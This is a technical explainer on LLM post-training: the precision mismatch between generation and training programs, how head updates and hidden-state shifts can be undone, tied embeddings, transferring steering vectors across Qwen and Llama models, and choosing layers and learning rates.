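Large reinforcement learning runs usually split the work between two programs. One generates responses quickly, and the other recomputes their probabilities and calculates the gradients. The probabilities should match when both programs use the same weights, but the programs round intermediate results differently. As a result, the training program learns from responses sampled from a slightly different policy than the one it computes.

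Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement on a token as

k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

where p is the training program's probability, k is the ratio of p to the generating program's probability, and ε is the difference between their log-odds. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can store a logit between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If one logit lands a single step apart in the two programs, k is about 1.07 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 1.001 for one with a probability of 0.99. An error of 7% on one token hardly matters, but a long response contains thousands of tokens.

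MiniMax found that the disagreement prevented the reward from growing. It analyzed the model layer by layer and traced the disagreement mainly to large values at the head. Computing the head in 32-bit precision raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and training then worked. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller models with a more conventional design.

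Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested the same fix in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a Meta-led study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted curves to the results of an eight-billion-parameter model to estimate the pass rate it would approach with unlimited training. Computing the head in 32 bits raised this estimate from 0.52 to 0.61. But the benefit depended on the rest of the method. Removing the fix from their final recipe made little difference for this model, while the fix helped with other loss functions and with a larger mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, also reports computing the head in 32 bits, as well as the softmax inside attention.

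In other experiments, the problem came from the body of the model. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, trained four Qwen-family models that all collapsed under the default settings. Making the two programs round at the same points in the calculation that encodes token positions prevented the collapse without any change to the head. They measured the average disagreement between the programs in three of the models, and this fix reduced it by only 3 to 22%, so the average is a poor guide to whether training will collapse.

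*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Jais ran on different makers' chips, a 32-bit head had almost no effect on the mismatch, but more precise normalisation and attention reduced it. Yu and colleagues found that errors in a conventional model looked like ordinary rounding, whereas mixture-of-experts models had occasional very large errors, partly because the two programs sent tokens through different parts of the model. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching to another 16-bit format, which stores more digits, made the mismatch about 24 times smaller without treating the head separately.

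Computing the head in 32 bits is therefore a sensible precaution, though how much it helps depends on the model and the software. It is not a reason for or against updating the head, because precision only concerns how the program computes Wh. A developer can compute a frozen head in 32 bits while training only the body.

### What can be undone

It is easier to remove a harmful update and find out what it did if the program keeps the change separate from the original weights. Keeping it separate matters more for this than the update's location. The table uses the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, with 32-bit numbers for the shift and the adapter and 16-bit numbers for the full head.

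| | Separate shift | Separate rank-one head adapter | Change merged into the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 4,096 | 156,032 | 622 million |
| Size | 16 KB | 0.6 MB | 1.2 GB |
| To undo it | Stop adding the vector | Detach the adapter | Restore the saved head |

A shift is the easiest to inspect because one list of logit changes describes its effect in every context. Inspecting an adapter also requires hidden states from typical prompts to find the strength and sign of the changes. After a merge, subtracting the original head from the new one gives the total change but doesn't show which conversation caused which part.

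Subtracting a merged adapter doesn't always restore the original weights exactly. With three significant digits, adding 0.07 to 9.96 gives 10.0 after rounding, and subtracting 0.07 from that gives 9.93. Very small changes may disappear when a program merges them into 16-bit weights. Keeping a copy of the original matrix is safer.

Removing one update from the middle of a series is harder. Suppose the program has made ten updates and the third came from a false verdict. Subtracting the third vector leaves seven later ones that the program computed from answers influenced by the mistake. A clean repair requires returning to the state after the second update and replaying the fourth through tenth, so the log must contain the prompts, responses, verdicts and settings as well as the vectors. Even then, the model might have given different later responses without the mistake, and users never judged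 those.

Discarding an update also leaves the conversation unchanged. If a shift made the model write a false statement at turn 3, the model still reads that statement at turn 4, and it can influence the answer after the vector is gone. To undo the effect fully, the program must remove the affected responses from the conversation, along with any stored keys and values computed from them.

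## Does the better choice depend on the model?

The better choice probably depends on the model, but no experiment has compared head updates with hidden-state shifts while varying only one property of the model. The models that Wei and colleagues tested differ in size, width, family and training. The clearest differences between models come from experiments with steering vectors and with adapters in the body. In those experiments, a layer or learning rate that worked well or did no harm in one model sometimes brought no gain in another, or ruined its answers.

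### Tied embeddings

When the embeddings are tied, a head update also changes the vectors the model uses for its input tokens. This follows from the architecture, though nobody has measured the effect for these updates. In the three-token example, the head update against A changes A's row from (1, 0) to about (0.78, 0) and B's row from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.99, 0.6). If the matrix is tied, the model also uses these new rows whenever A or B appears in its input. B's vector has turned about 5.5 degrees towards A's, so the model now treats B in the input as slightly more like A, although the feedback was only about producing A as output.

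In a conversation, this would mostly affect how the model processes its own rejected answer, because that answer is part of the next prompt and the update changes the rows of its tokens the most. The stored keys and values would also be out of date, as they are after a body update. A final-state shift or a separate head adapter avoids both problems.

Small updates should do little harm even in a shared matrix. If the final hidden state has a length of 100 and a token's row has a length of 1, changing the token's logit by 0.5 requires changing the row by only 0.005, or 0.5%. The risk is greater when a developer trains the head for a long time and keeps the result.

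Two of the models in the direct comparison, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, tie their embeddings, while the models with seven billion parameters or more do not. Wei and colleagues do not mention tying, but they describe a separate adapter, so training should have left the input table unchanged. Their settings use the option names of PEFT, a widely used adapter library. PEFT warns users that merging an adapter into a tied head can cause trouble. It is safe to merge after giving the head its own copy of the matrix, which for Qwen3-0.6B adds 156 million parameters, about a quarter of the model's size.

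### Width and vocabulary

The table compares the sizes of a shift, a rank-one head adapter and the whole head in three Qwen3 models. It uses the vocabulary size of 151,936 tokens listed in the Qwen3 configuration files on Hugging Face.

| Model | Width | Shift | Rank-one head adapter | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 152,960 | 156 million |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2,048 | 153,984 | 311 million |
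| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 156,032 | 622 million |

From the smallest model to the largest, the shift quadruples in size but the adapter grows by only 2%, because the vocabulary accounts for nearly all of the adapter's size. The adapter is therefore a much larger share of a small model's parameters. Wei and colleagues' figure of 0.002% is correct for the 8B model, but they tested forgetting on the 0.6B model, where the adapter is about 0.025% of the parameters.

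These counts do not determine how strongly an update acts, because ROSA's solver adjusts for them. Width matters because of the softmax bottleneck, which noticeably hurt performance once the rank fell below about 1,000. The two smallest models in the comparison have widths close to 1,000, so updating the head should have more of an advantage in them.

The results are weak evidence that it does. In the main comparison, updating the head scored an average of 0.5 points higher than shifting the hidden states on the two small models and 0.6 points lower on the three larger ones. Differences this small could easily be chance. The small models also have tied embeddings and are less capable, so their smaller width may not be the cause.

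### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues tested whether steering vectors trained in one model also work in a close relative with the same width and number of layers. They used one vector per layer and the same six mathematics benchmarks as before. To compare pairs of models, they calculated

share of gain = (accuracy with the other model's vectors − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with its own vectors − accuracy with none)

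A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative value means they lower accuracy. The table shows 8 of the 14 pairs, with accuracy in per cent. "Instruct" marks a version trained to follow instructions, and "Math" marks one specialised in mathematics.

| Vectors from | Used in | No vectors | Borrowed vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
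|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |
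| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 15.8 | 42.8 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |

In the other six pairs, the share was between 0.21 and 0.36, so further training seems to leave many useful directions in the hidden states partly intact.

The shares can mislead, because they depend on how much the receiving model gains from its own vectors. The share of −0.34 is a loss of only one percentage point, and it looks large because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained just three points from its own vectors. Most of the loss came from two sets of competition problems, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose slightly. Among the 1.5B models, the base model's vectors added 9.8 points to the instruct version, and the instruct version's vectors added 8.5 points to the base model. These gains are much closer than the shares of 0.94 and 0.38 suggest. Among the 7B models,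 the borrowed vectors added more points to the base model than to the instruct version, though the shares suggest the opposite.

The prompt format mattered as much as the choice of model. With the borrowed vectors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 0.74 of the gain when Sinii and colleagues gave it the base model's prompt template. With the chat template from their main experiments, the borrowed vectors changed its accuracy from 11.8% to 11.7%, while its own vectors raised it to 26.1%. Some of the 0.74 may therefore come from the vectors helping the model handle an unfamiliar template, since it solved only 3.3% of the problems with the base model's template and no vectors.

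These experiments measure how well a trained change survives further training, which is useful to a developer who wants to keep the change when upgrading a model. They do not show whether updating the head or the hidden states is better in each model, and nobody has run the same test with head updates.

Copying a vector between unrelated models makes little sense, even if their hidden states have the same width. Rotating a model's final hidden states and the rows of its head together changes the entries of every vector but leaves every logit the same, so the entries have no meaning outside that model. The logit changes that a shift causes are still meaningful in another model with the same vocabulary. One could in principle look for a vector in the second model that causes nearly the same changes, but this is untested.

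Wei and colleagues' results also weakly suggest that later training can matter as much as the original model family. They tested two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. ROSA raised accuracy on MATH by 2.6 points in the Llama-based model and 2.2 in the Qwen-based one, compared with 10 to 16 points in ordinary Qwen models of similar size. But on MATH-500, the two DeepSeek models gained 11 and 15 points, about as much as the ordinary ones. Both scored below 8% on both benchmarks without updates, so problems with answer length or format may explain more of this pattern than the models' hidden states do.

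### The best layer differs between families

Last-layer vectors helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best middle layer can also differ between model families, even when the models have the same number of layers.

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors as a temporary aid while training LoRA adapters on example answers. For each example, they took the difference between the model's average hidden state on the reference answer and its average hidden state on its own answer. During training, they moved the hidden states at one layer slightly in that direction. They removed the vector before testing, so any gain had to come from the trained weights.

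They used the layer just past the middle of each model, which is layer 15 in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and tuned the vector's strength only on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaged over four datasets, the vector added 1.8 to 2.7 points in three Qwen models but only 0.23 in the Llama model. On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 61.8% with the vector and 62.1% without it. Adding the vector at layer 10, 13 or 19 instead, with the same strength, gave the Llama model a better score than ordinary training.

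This is good evidence that a layer that works in one model can fail in another, but it does not give a rule for choosing a layer. The Llama model did equally well at layers 10 and 19, on either side of the layer that failed, so the best layer is not simply earlier or later than in Qwen. Chen and colleagues repeated some Qwen runs with three random seeds but did not repeat any Llama runs, so some of this irregular pattern may be noise.

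They recommend a short search for each new model. The developer trains for a quarter of an epoch (one pass through the data) at each candidate layer, then picks the layer that does best on 500 held-out training examples. The search selected layer 15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 10 for Llama-3.2-3B, both among the best on the test set. With accuracy around 60%, a score on 500 examples has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the search can rule out a bad layer but can't reliably show which of two good layers is better.

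The best layer also depends on what the vector is for. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Chen and colleagues computed the direction that separates correct from wrong answers at the same middle layer. They used it to rank wrong answers by how closely they resembled correct ones, rather than adding it to the hidden states. This gives a training signal even when every answer to a problem is wrong and so earns the same reward. With this addition, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.8% to 84.5%, a larger gain than in either Qwen model tested. The two families are not strictly comparable here, because the researchers trained all of the Llama model's weights but only adapters in the Qwen models.

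The effect also depended on when the vector was used. Using it during training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.1% to 64.1%. Adding the same kind of vector at the same layer to the ordinarily trained model during testing lowered accuracy to 44.4%. A layer that works well for shaping a permanent body update may therefore be a poor choice for a test-time shift.

### The same learning rate can do nothing or ruin a model

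Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, studied how large the update at each layer should be. Like SLOT, their method trains on the prompt before the model answers and discards the update afterwards. SLOT changes the final hidden state, while their method changes the body through rank-four adapters on the query and value matrices of every layer. The evidence on this question is indirect because the updates use no feedback on the model's answers and never change the head.

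A small separate network takes a summary of the prompt as input and sets the learning rate for each of these matrices at each step. For each combination of model and dataset, Xu and colleagues trained this network on about 30,000 examples with known answers. The table shows the average loss per token of the reference answer on AdaptEval, a mixed set of questions and instructions. A lower loss is better.

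| Model | Learning rate | No update | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | fixed | 2.21 | 2.19 | 11.50 |
| | varies by step | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.27 |
| | varies by step and layer | 2.21 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | fixed | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| | varies by step | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| | varies by step and layer | 2.18 | 2.11 | 1.89 |

At a fixed learning rate, five steps hardly affected Qwen3-32B but severely degraded the Llama model. A loss of 2.21 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.11 for each correct token, and a loss of 11.5 to about 0.00001. Smaller models showed the same contrast on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions. After five steps at a fixed rate, a score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 0.277 to 0.029 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and rose from 0.132 to 0.150 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Researchers who used the same learning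 rate for both families could easily conclude that body updates are dangerous in one and useless in the other, when the step size was wrong for each.

Varying the rates by layer as well as by step, rather than by step alone, lowered the loss after five steps by a further 0.56 in the Llama model and 0.20 in Qwen3-32B. The best rates followed no simple trend with depth. Neighbouring layers, or the query and value matrices of a single layer, could need rates that differed by orders of magnitude. In Llama-3.2-3B, several layers consistently needed very small updates.

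The network had seen correct answers from the same dataset during its training, so part of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer counts as correct in that dataset. The benefit for generated text was also less consistent. After five steps with layer-wise rates, the overlap score rose from 0.233 to 0.273 for the 70B Llama model on AdaptEval but fell from 0.277 to 0.251 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on NQ-Open.

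### How to compare locations on a particular model

Since no property of a model reliably predicts the best location, a developer should compare the options on the model in question, using the same update rule at each location and scaling the updates to change the output probability by the same amount. Matching learning rates or vector lengths does not make the comparison fair. When Chen and colleagues added their vector at every layer, at the strength meant for a single layer, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an empty or cut-off final answer to about 92% of the GSM8K problems. This result is better evidence about the total size of the change than about where it was applied.

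The test can start with answers that the unmodified model got wrong. For each one, the program computes the direction of the update at each location, then tries several step sizes until the log-probability of the rejected answer falls by the same amount for every location, such as 0.6. It should measure the actual fall, since a first-order estimate can be wrong for larger steps. Each trial of a head update or final-state shift only requires recomputing the logits from stored hidden states, while a change in a lower layer also requires rerunning the layers above it.

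Even then, one update may change the model more than the other. In the three-token example, the head update and the shift both lower A's probability to 0.364, but the KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.08 for the head update and 0.10 for the shift. It is therefore worth repeating the comparison with the KL divergence matched instead, and measuring how much each update changes the answers to unrelated prompts.

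Every location should start from the same failed answers and use the prompt template that users will get, because the template mattered so much for Llama. A developer who tries several layers should choose the layer on one set of problems and compute the final score on another, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. About 320 problems are enough to distinguish a five-point difference from chance, on the same assumptions that gave 8,000 for a one-point difference.
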